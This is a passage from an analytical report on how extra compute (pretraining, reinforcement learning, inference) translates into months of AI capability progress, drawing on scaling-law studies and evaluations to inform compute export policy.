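The average gain is the same in every row. At the frontier's average pace of 59 points a year, a 4x infusion is worth 6 months on the smooth curve. With one large threshold, it has a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing and a 30 per cent chance of being worth 20 months, which also averages 6 months. The middle row may explain why broad benchmarks rise steadily even if individual skills appear suddenly, because an index that combines many tasks averages over many thresholds.

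Someone who values each point equally has no reason to prefer one row to another, but a government worried about one dangerous ability does, because only the last row describes its problem. That row gives a 30 per cent chance of acquiring the ability at once, which a figure of six months summarises poorly.

The probabilities depend heavily on the assumed range. If the threshold lay somewhere within one order of magnitude, a 4x infusion would have a 60 per cent chance of crossing it and a 10x infusion would be certain to. If the range were four orders of magnitude, the chances would be 15 and 25 per cent. The probabilities also fall if the ability might need something other than compute. If there is only an even chance that any threshold exists within the two orders, the original 30 and 50 per cent become 15 and 25.

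A developer that is catching up faces less uncertainty about where the threshold lies than one at the frontier. If the leader has ten times the recipient's effective compute and already has the ability, the threshold must lie within that factor of ten, provided that both developers use equally good methods and train for similar skills. A 4x infusion then gives the recipient a 60 per cent chance of gaining the ability. The leader's older models can narrow the range further.

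Small increases also add up. A 1.5x increase in compute has only a 9 per cent chance of crossing a threshold in the two-order range, which may look like an acceptable risk to an official considering one export licence. Four such increases in succession multiply compute by 5 and have a 35 per cent chance of crossing the threshold.

### What earlier arrival is worth

A threshold doesn't change the number of months an infusion gains, because of the cancellation described earlier, but it concentrates the value of those months around a single date. Suppose an ability appears at 20 times the recipient's present effective compute. If the recipient grows at the frontier's rate of 15x a year, it would reach that threshold in about 13 months without an infusion. It would take about 7 months after a 4x infusion, which leaves 5x to go, and about 3 months after a 10x infusion, which leaves 2x. The infusions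 bring the date forward by the usual 6 and 10 months, but neither gives the recipient the ability on the day the chips arrive.

If capability rises smoothly with compute, those months give the recipient a somewhat better model throughout. If an ability appears only at a threshold, the recipient gains nothing at first and then gets the whole ability early. Suppose defenders need 9 months to prepare for it, for example by repairing vulnerable software. They would be ready in time without an infusion and too late with either one. A 1.5x infusion would bring the date forward by less than 2 months, and defenders would still be ready in time. The effect of gaining a month can therefore be negligible or large, depending on the defenders' schedule.

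Better forecasts of the threshold would therefore change the value of an infusion more than a better estimate of the frontier rate would. Continuous tests can improve these forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one, PassUntil, that can detect very small chances of success, so researchers can use small models to predict how likely a larger one is to solve a given task. If such a test placed the threshold between 5x and 10x the recipient's current compute, a 4x infusion could not cross it at once, but a 10x infusion certainly would.

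## How reinforcement learning scales compared with pretraining

Most of the curves in the earlier sections come from pretraining, or from models that had little RL. A recipient can also spend its new chips on RL, as the leading developers increasingly do. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

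A tenfold increase in RL compute probably improves capability less than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The size of the difference is uncertain because published measurements use different metrics and mostly come from small models.

### Why RL learns less from each operation

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model existing text and corrects its prediction of every token. In RL, the model has to write the text itself. Khatri and colleagues trained models on maths problems with a typical procedure. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, and a program marked every attempt right or wrong. An attempt could run to 14,336 tokens, so one step could produce about 11 million tokens of text but only 768 marks.

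A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information. A token of ordinary text carries about 2.7 bits for a model with a pretraining loss of 1.9, so 14,336 tokens carry about 39,000 bits. Ord similarly estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each FLOP as pretraining does. These ratios overstate pretraining's advantage, because most of the information in a web page is irrelevant to solving maths problems, whereas every mark concerns the task the developer wants the model to learn.

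The procedure compares each attempt with the average of the 16 attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong. This almost never happens when the model solves a problem half the time, but it happens about 19 per cent of the time when the model's success rate is 90 per cent, and 85 per cent of the time when it is 99 per cent. The figures are the same for success rates of 10 and 1 per cent. RL therefore works best on problems of medium difficulty, and a fixed collection contains fewer of them as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they dropped each problem once the model solved it at least 90 per cent of the time.

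RL also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In a typical run, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs to generate attempts and only 16 to update the model. A model generates one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle while it fetches data from memory. GPUs can also sit idle waiting for one another. Generating attempts in a continuous stream instead of in separate batches let runs reach about the same final performance with much less compute.

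A chip's peak operations per second is a worse guide to its value in RL than in pretraining. Nvidia's H20, with its large memory bandwidth, may be worth more in RL than that figure suggests.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how performance rises with RL compute. Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. They held back 1,000 maths problems from the training collection, tested the model on them every 100 steps, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

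pass rate = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> ÷ C)<sup>B</sup>)

R<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C is the RL compute spent so far. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

When the formula was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. A forecast for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also held when its run continued from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of one smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

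A power law with a ceiling, the usual shape for pretraining, did much worse than the S-curve. Fitted to the 8-billion-parameter run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 1.0, but the real curve levelled off near 0.65. When the researchers left out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's was 0.645 both times. An analyst who relied on the first power law would expect more compute to solve another third of the problems, although the run had almost nothing left to gain.

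The value of an infusion also depends on how steep the curve is. In one set of 16,000-hour runs, the best recipe had a B of about 2, which means a model needs only nine times as much compute to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of its possible gain. A 10x infusion would therefore give a recipient at the bottom of the curve nearly all the gain available from longer training, and a second 10x infusion would add almost nothing.

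However, the ceiling applies only to one combination of model, problems and training recipe. In these experiments, more compute mostly meant more passes over the same 52,000 or so problems with the same model. Llama 4 Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute. Allowing the model to write 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches of problems. A recipient that spends its infusion on a bigger model or longer attempts may therefore keep gaining after one that only trains for longer would have stopped.

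Software changes can also raise the ceiling. Changing the numerical precision of one part of the calculation raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 on an early version of the recipe, a level the uncorrected version would not have reached with any amount of extra compute. The researchers' original baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many attempts ran past the length limit. A developer with such a recipe would gain little from an infusion, although it can now copy a better one.

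### A power law across model sizes

Khatri and colleagues mainly varied the length of training. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model as well. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 maths problems. Their measure is the share of 500 held-back problems that a model gets wrong, which they call test loss, although it is not the prediction error that pretraining researchers mean by that term. They fitted a power law:

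log(share wrong) = −k × log(C) + E

E sets the starting level, and k is the learning efficiency, which depends on the number of parameters N:

k = K<sub>max</sub> ÷ (1 + N<sub>0</sub> ÷ N)

A larger model learns more from each increase in compute, but its efficiency, k, can never exceed K<sub>max</sub>. N<sub>0</sub> is the model size at which k is half of K<sub>max</sub>. In the experiments, the benefit of model size began to shrink beyond 32 billion parameters.

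If k is 0.1, which is within the range that Tan and colleagues plot, a 10x infusion cuts the share of wrong answers by a fifth, for example from 50 to 40 per cent. A 4x infusion cuts it from 50 to about 44 per cent, and halving it from 50 to 25 per cent takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

The law fitted the results with an R-squared above 0.99. It also predicted the results of the 72-billion-parameter model from those of the smaller ones. A law of the same form fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, although the Llama models performed worse at a given size.

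Tan and colleagues' power law has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to conflict with Khatri and colleagues' results. This is probably because the two studies cover different stretches of the curve. Tan and colleagues' runs used up to about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and the flattening may come with more compute. The power law is a reasonable guide for a recipient that has done little RL, but it does not support the claim that a 10x increase would still bring worthwhile gains for a developer that has already done a lot.

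A recipient of new chips may not need many new problems to use them for RL. Training 25 times on the same problems worked as well as training once on 25 times as many, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting. RL on maths improved other maths scores but did little for coding and science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. An estimate in months based on maths scores would therefore overstate the gain in general capability.

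### Straight line or S-curve

Meta's account of Muse Spark (April 2026) describes a third shape, in which scores rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. However, these scores were on the training problems, and a model can improve on problems it has already seen without improving as much on new ones.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the log-linear and S-shaped curves can be told apart. The researchers trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems and a second on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to benchmark scores from the first 200 training steps, where the curves were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice the amount used for fitting.

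The maths-only model's scores stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of the model that also trained on coding levelled off, so the line increasingly overestimated them. Forecasts were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning.

A 4x or 10x infusion takes a recipient much further past its existing data than this test did. If the recipient's runs fit both curves equally well, it cannot reliably tell whether the next tenfold increase in RL will bring a full gain or almost none.

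Cheng and colleagues also suggest that RL levels off because it mainly changes how likely a model is to choose one strategy over another. Progress would then be quick while the model is moving towards strategies that work, and slow once it chooses them nearly every time. Their analysis of 240 questions partly supports this. The average number of distinct strategies in 16 attempts fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 afterwards, but about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, while others may have been too rare to appear in so few attempts.

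### Evidence from game-playing agents

The evidence covering the widest range of compute comes from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. They rated the agents using Elo, the system used for chess players. Two agents played the same set of game levels separately, and the one with the higher score on each level won that level.

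Elo rose by about 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. A lead of that size means winning about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted these trend lines to runs of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. At 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the best agents were about 40 points below the line in one game and 40 above it in the other. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the largest run used for fitting, they were about 80 points below the line in both games, which is the Elo the lines predict for less than half as much compute.

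This is only modest evidence for diminishing returns, since the agents still improved a great deal. In Craftax the largest run reached 54.0 per cent of the maximum score, against a previous published best of 20.6 per cent, though it used over 30 times as much playing experience.

Forecasts based on average game score were much worse than those based on Elo, because a game's points do not rise evenly with skill. In Craftax, a smaller agent also briefly overtook a larger one as compute increased. The researchers suggest that the agents had stopped fighting enemies and learned to enter a dungeon instead, and that this change needed no extra capacity. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every RL environment. Nobody knows how far the results apply to language models, which begin RL with extensive knowledge from pretraining.

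### Why the exponents cannot be compared

Each study reports a number for how fast performance rises with compute, but the numbers describe different things.

| Study | How compute increases | What the researchers measure | Fitted shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Longer training, in GPU-hours | Pass rate on held-back maths problems | S-curve with a ceiling |
| Tan and colleagues | Longer training at several model sizes, in FLOP | Share of held-back maths problems wrong | Power law |
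| Meta's Muse Spark | More RL steps | Scores on training problems | Log-linear |
| Cheng and colleagues | Longer training, in GPU-hours or steps | Scores on maths, coding and planning tests | Log-linear or S-curve |
| Zheng and colleagues | Larger agents and longer training, in FLOP | Elo in two games | Log-linear |

The same improvement from RL can be described by different scaling figures, depending on the formula and the assumed ceiling. Suppose that a model's pass rate was 15 per cent before RL, and that ten times as much RL compute raises it from 50 to 60 per cent. The log-linear slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. Tan and colleagues' exponent k is 0.10, because the share of wrong answers falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Khatri and colleagues' exponent B is 0.59 if the ceiling is 65 per cent, but 0.21 if the ceiling is 100 per cent.

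The fitted value of B also depends on how compute is measured. Cheng and colleagues fitted the S-curve to one model's scores on problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, and found a B of 1.71 when they counted GPU-hours and 3.05 when they counted training steps. The model's attempts became longer during training, so later steps used more compute. Gains also vary by test, with the maths-only model gaining about 13 points on AIME 2024 for every tenfold increase in GPU-hours, but only about 3 on a coding benchmark.

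None of these numbers can replace Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.454, because it describes task length rather than test scores. Putting k = 0.1 into the output route would give a meaningless figure of about 2 months for a 10x infusion. To compare RL with pretraining, an analyst needs to know how much of each produces the same improvement on the same test.

### Ord's exchange rates

Ord made such a comparison in October 2025, using charts OpenAI had published to promote its reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 announcement showed accuracy on AIME rising with RL compute and, separately, with inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord inferred that both were logarithmic and covered about a 100x range.

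Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while more RL raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, roughly half the slope. In a later chart from the launch of o3, accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. Ord concluded that it takes about 10,000x more RL to match the gain from 100x more inference. On the same basis, 10x more RL gives about the same gain as 3x more inference.

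He found some support for the rule in comparisons of OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same results on coding and science tests. This second comparison supports the rule only if GPT-5 was trained with ten times as much RL as o3, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

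To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates, one by researcher Andy Jones and one by Epoch AI, that 1,000x more inference gives about the same gain as 100x more training compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching 100x more pretraining would take 1,000,000x more RL. Ord notes that pretraining compute grew roughly 100x from each numbered GPT model to the next between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

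Under these equivalences, the same gain takes two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, three of inference or six of RL, so their relative exponents are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying RL compute by ten is then equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 2.2. For inference, the equivalent is 10<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 4.6.

The AIME slopes, about 16 points for every tenfold increase in RL, are at least plausible, since they lie between the 13 and 22 points that Cheng and colleagues' two models gained on AIME 2024. They are far shallower than the S-curves Khatri and colleagues found. With a B of about 2, going from a fifth to four-fifths of the possible gain takes only 4x more compute, not 10,000x. A likely reason is that each of Khatri and colleagues' runs used one model and one collection of problems. A frontier developer that keeps adding problems and improving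 its methods may pass through a series of steep S-curves that together look like one long, shallow rise.

### Months for each kind of compute

The relative exponent, r, fits into the input route:

months = 12 × r × log(m) ÷ log(g)

The table applies Ord's exchange rates with the frontier growing 15x a year, as in the standard case. This assumes the 15x is growth in pretraining-equivalent compute, so the figures are illustrative.

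| Use of the infusion | Relative exponent | 4x infusion (months) | 10x infusion (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Inference | 2/3 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| RL | 1/3 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

If the frontier also increases its effective RL compute 15x a year, its total progress is a third faster than the table assumes. A 10x increase in RL alone is then worth about 2.6 months, and a 10x increase in pretraining alone is worth about 7.7. A recipient that increases both by 10x gains the usual 10 months.

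A 10x increase in RL can take little extra compute, because RL often starts from a small base. Suppose a developer uses 3.75 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Increasing RL 10x would raise its total training compute by a third and be worth 3.4 months. Using the same extra compute for pretraining instead would increase pretraining 1.34x, which is worth about 1.3 months.

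RL's compute advantage over pretraining disappears as RL's share of total compute grows. Ord points to an xAI chart suggesting that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that level, scaling RL 10x takes 5.5x as much total compute and gains the same 3.4 months. Using the same extra compute for pretraining would scale pretraining 10x and gain 10.2 months.

Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about 1,000,000x while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another 1,000,000x would increase the total cost by about the same factor. For Grok 4, which used 200,000 GPUs, he calculated that this would mean building five data centres of the same size for each of those GPUs and using five years' worth of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one more cheap 10x increase before RL compute became as expensive to scale as pretraining.

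### Objections to the exchange rates

A reader of Ord's post objected that he had confused how much compute RL needs with the slope of its scaling curve. If RL always learned 10,000 times less than pretraining from each FLOP, its curve would lie four orders of magnitude further to the right but would be just as steep, so a 10x increase in compute would bring the same gain. An exponent of 1/3 is justified only if the information RL gets from each FLOP falls faster than it does in pretraining as compute grows.

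The objection shows that the small amount of information in each mark does not explain the shallow slope. It does not refute the slope itself, which Ord read from the charts. There are also reasons to expect the information to fall. A better model solves more problems on every attempt, so it learns nothing from more of its attempts. Developers can give it harder and longer tasks, but an attempt that is twice as long uses at least twice as much compute and may still receive only one mark.

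Another commenter argued that the exchange rate leaves out the main reason for doing RL, which is that it might raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. The commenter asked whether xAI could have matched Grok 4 by running its purely pretrained version with 100x more inference. If not, RL and inference are not interchangeable beyond a certain point, and an exponent measured below that point undervalues RL.

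Cheng and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence on this. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On four of their six benchmarks, one attempt by the maths-trained Qwen model was about as good as four by the original. With 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024, the original solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 25. On a planning task called BoxNet, the trained model solved 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts, compared with 34 per cent for the original. RL raised the limit on BoxNet and may have lowered it on AIME, though the two-problem difference could be chance. Repeated attempts are a crude form of inference scaling, since they help a user only if the right answer can be recognised.

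Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful. In OpenAI's first reasoning models, RL let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and he thinks most of the gain came from this longer reasoning. But the developer must pay for those tokens every time someone uses the model. If he is right, a recipient that uses its whole infusion for RL training and has no chips left for longer reasoning will get only part of the benefit.

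Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the data on RL are limited and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. The first point is hard to dispute, because the slopes come from one company's charts of one mathematics contest, and some of the axes have no numbers. Jones's estimate, one of the two linking inference to pretraining, comes from programs that play board games.

Small changes in these inputs make a large difference. If inference were as effective as pretraining, the exponent for RL would be 1/2 and a 10x increase in RL would be worth 5.1 months. If RL needed three times as many orders of magnitude as inference, instead of twice as many, its exponent would be 2/9 and the same 10x increase would be worth 2.3 months. Later research, such as Shen and colleagues (2026), relates the return on RL directly to the amount of pretraining, without going through inference.

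Epoch AI's second point weakens Ord's forecast more than it weakens the estimate in months. If better methods greatly reduce the compute RL needs, developers can keep improving their models without 1,000,000 times as many chips. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that RL methods could still improve a lot in 2025. Frontier progress has not visibly slowed since Ord wrote, but his argument was only about compute's contribution, and better software or pretraining could have made up for a smaller contribution from compute.

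More efficient RL does not make extra chips worth more months of progress, though, because the leaders also benefit from the better methods every year. If better methods let the frontier's effective RL compute grow 150x a year instead of 15x, while its effective pretraining compute still grew 15x, a 10x increase in a recipient's RL compute would be worth about 2.1 months instead of 2.6.

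## What extra compute buys when a model is used

A developer that receives new chips can run its existing models on them instead of using them for training. This extra inference compute adds months of progress only if the developer uses more compute on each task.

### Better answers or more answers

A model that gets more compute for a task can reason for longer, check its work with tools, or make several attempts so the user can pick the best. This makes it more capable, because it can solve problems it would otherwise fail. The same chips could instead run more copies of the model, but a figure in months doesn't count those extra copies. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives the example of a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and uses another 10<sup>26</sup> to run. Doubling the compute used to run it doubles its output but doesn't make the model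 more capable.

Suppose a developer handles 1 million tasks a day and an infusion gives it ten times as many chips for this work. The table shows three ways to use them. The calculations are illustrative and use a relative exponent of 2/3 for inference, from Ord's exchange rates, and a frontier growing 15x a year.

| Use of the new chips | Tasks a day | Compute per task | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
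| More tasks | 10 million | 1x | 0 |
| Some of each | 3.2 million | 3.2x | 3.4 |
| More compute per task | 1 million | 10x | 6.8 |

The top row has no value in months, although serving ten times as many users could be worth more to a company than giving better answers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, developers short of compute have a harder time serving many users. The number of copies can also grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6x.

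### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can reach the same performance with different mixtures of training compute and inference compute per task, and an equal-capability curve joins these mixtures. If inference has a relative exponent of r, a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by multiplying inference compute per task by 10<sup>1/r</sup>, which is 10x if r is 1 and about 32x if r is 2/3.

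*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured such a trade in the board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. The trained programs then played with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. On a 9-by-9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to perform equally well, so r was about 0.85. The trade stopped at one position per move, the smallest possible search.

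Jones had thought compute during play was much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. The substitution probably works because a search during play only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended the analysis to language models and several other techniques. They expected that 10 to 100 times more inference compute could reduce training compute by about 10x for most language tasks, and that 100 to 1,000 times more could reduce it by about 100x for tasks that need step-by-step reasoning. If a program can easily check answers, as with coding problems that come with automatic tests, a developer can generate huge numbers of answers and keep one that works. They estimated that up to a million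 times more inference compute might reduce training compute by at least 1,000x in these cases, but had low confidence in this estimate because it extrapolated over twice the range of their data.

These curves are roughly L-shaped because training and inference compute can replace each other only up to a point. A model with too little training stops gaining from more attempts when none of them is right or nobody can identify the right one. A heavily trained model still has to make at least one attempt, and in Hex the larger networks could not reach perfect play without some search. Villalobos and Atkinson expected most single techniques to save about a factor of ten in compute, and combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000.

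### The same science score with 14 times the tokens

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same tradeoff between training and inference compute in recent language models. The paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, was part of a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The ban would be less effective if developers could compensate with more inference compute.

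Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they used on a benchmark, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP reached 70 per cent with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needed 1.6 million. If these are totals for one pass through the test, the larger models used about 560 tokens a question and the smaller ones about 8,000.

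The article gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts imply 1.16, because 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4. A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be 25x, which would mean the smaller models needed about 2.8 million tokens. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and 14.4x is close to Jones's 15x. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups contain different models with different software, and most of the training figures are estimates.

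A cleaner comparison in the same article uses two open OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Each of these rates comes from only two reasoning settings, but they suggest that extra inference is a poorer substitute for training on hard tasks than on easy ones.

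### What happened when AISI raised the budget

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested extra inference compute more directly. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. Each model could submit many answers to the same task, and when its working text grew too long, it replaced the earlier part with a summary. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right.

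The table shows the average gain from the usual budget, or the top of its usual range, to the largest one tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
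| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their budgets grew little, with Terminal-Bench's rising by only 1.4x. On HealthBench, though, even 625 times as many tokens added almost nothing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

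AISI also reports that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues' detailed results support this on only some benchmarks. They measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had started to solve tasks, and ranked the models by release date. Newer models clearly gained more on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and a set of hacking challenges for which AISI had earlier data. There was little or no such pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve tasks, so it could easily change with a different selection. Ruiloba Portilla, who looked mostly at question-and-answer tests, found no consistent trend either.

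Where the pattern holds, newer models gained mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A better model then has a higher inference exponent, and training and inference compute each make the other more useful. A recipient with an older model would get fewer months from a larger inference budget than a leader would, and could raise the value of its inference chips by first training a better model.

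### Returns that change with the size of the budget

The exponent can also change while a model works on a single task. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) let four AI agents work on open-ended problems, such as speeding up GPU code, with up to 100 million tokens each. They compared each agent's progress with that of a simple strategy that starts from scratch every time and keeps the best result.

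One simple way to use extra compute is to make more attempts at a task and keep the best. If two groups use the same model, and one makes n independent attempts while the other makes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first group wins with probability n ÷ (n + m). Ten attempts beat one about 91 per cent of the time, which is a lead of exactly 400 points in the Elo rating system. Compute grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so every tenfold increase in compute adds 400 points.

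Several agents gained faster than this at first, presumably because they built on what they had already tried. Their gains then slowed, and at the largest budgets all four gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. A recipient that gives its agents ten times as many tokens could therefore lose much of the benefit by running too few or too many sessions.

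Extra reasoning can make a model less accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two openly available 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME mathematics problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens, then fell.

### Did most recent gains come from inference?

Ord thinks most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer reasoning. He bases this on a comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from.

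For each of three benchmarks, Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token budgets and read off the score on that line at the number of tokens the older model had used. The difference between this score and the older model's is the gain from RL at equal compute, and the rest of the reasoning model's improvement is the gain from extra tokens. On the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, RL added 6 points and using up to 30 times as many tokens added another 28, so inference accounted for 82 per cent of the gain. Inference accounted for 63 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 92 per cent on a mock version of AIME.

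An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the share at about half. It treated the reasoning model with its thinking switched off as using no extra inference, although that model's answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for this, but it covers one pair of models from one company. Ord says RL would still have the smaller share if S-shaped curves replaced the straight lines.

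The percentages also make the split look cleaner than it is, because the older model would probably not have gained the same 28 points from running 30 times longer without the RL that makes long reasoning useful.

### Longer tasks also need more compute

Models may also use more compute because people give them longer tasks. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does the same work for 10 per cent of the price. A one-hour task costs $10 of compute and a ten-hour task costs $100, so compute per task rises tenfold but the model is still ten times cheaper than the person. If the developer instead spends $100 on the one-hour task to improve the model's chance of success, the model costs as much as the person, and another tenfold increase would make it ten times as expensive. Only this increase in spending on the same task supports the worry that progress now depends on increasingly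 expensive answers.

AISI has some evidence that longer tasks need more compute. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, it compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to complete each task with the time the task takes a skilled person. Token use rose roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long would take about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

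This objection does not affect Ord's calculation, because both of his models answered the same questions. It does matter when someone applies his conclusion to the growth of time horizons, because some of the growth in tokens comes from the tasks being larger.

A training infusion can also create a need for inference chips. With Whitfill and colleagues' exponent, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. On AISI's figures, the longest tasks the model could do would then take 2.1 to 2.8 times as many tokens as before. A developer with no spare inference chips could attempt them only by handling fewer tasks overall.

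A model can also appear to lack a capability when it has only run out of tokens. The simulated network attack described earlier would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### Ten times the compute per task, in months

Suppose that an infusion lets a recipient use ten times as much compute on each task and that the number of tasks stays the same. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that this often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of extra pretraining compute. The frontier's effective compute grows 1.18 orders of magnitude a year in the standard case, so the infusion is worth:

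12 × 0.5 ÷ 1.18 = 5 months, up to 12 × 1 ÷ 1.18 = 10 months

The table applies the same arithmetic to the individual trade-off rates.

| Source of the rate | Inference that replaces 10x training | 4x inference (months) | 10x inference (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15x | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, coding with few answers checked | 28x | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14x | 5.3 | 8.8 |
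| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25x | 4.4 | 7.3 |

The estimates in this table are close together, but Forethought's range draws on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it does not confirm them independently. All of the estimates assume that leaders do not increase compute per task. If leaders tripled it every year, ten times the inference compute would be worth about 6.5 months at Jones's rate instead of 8.7.

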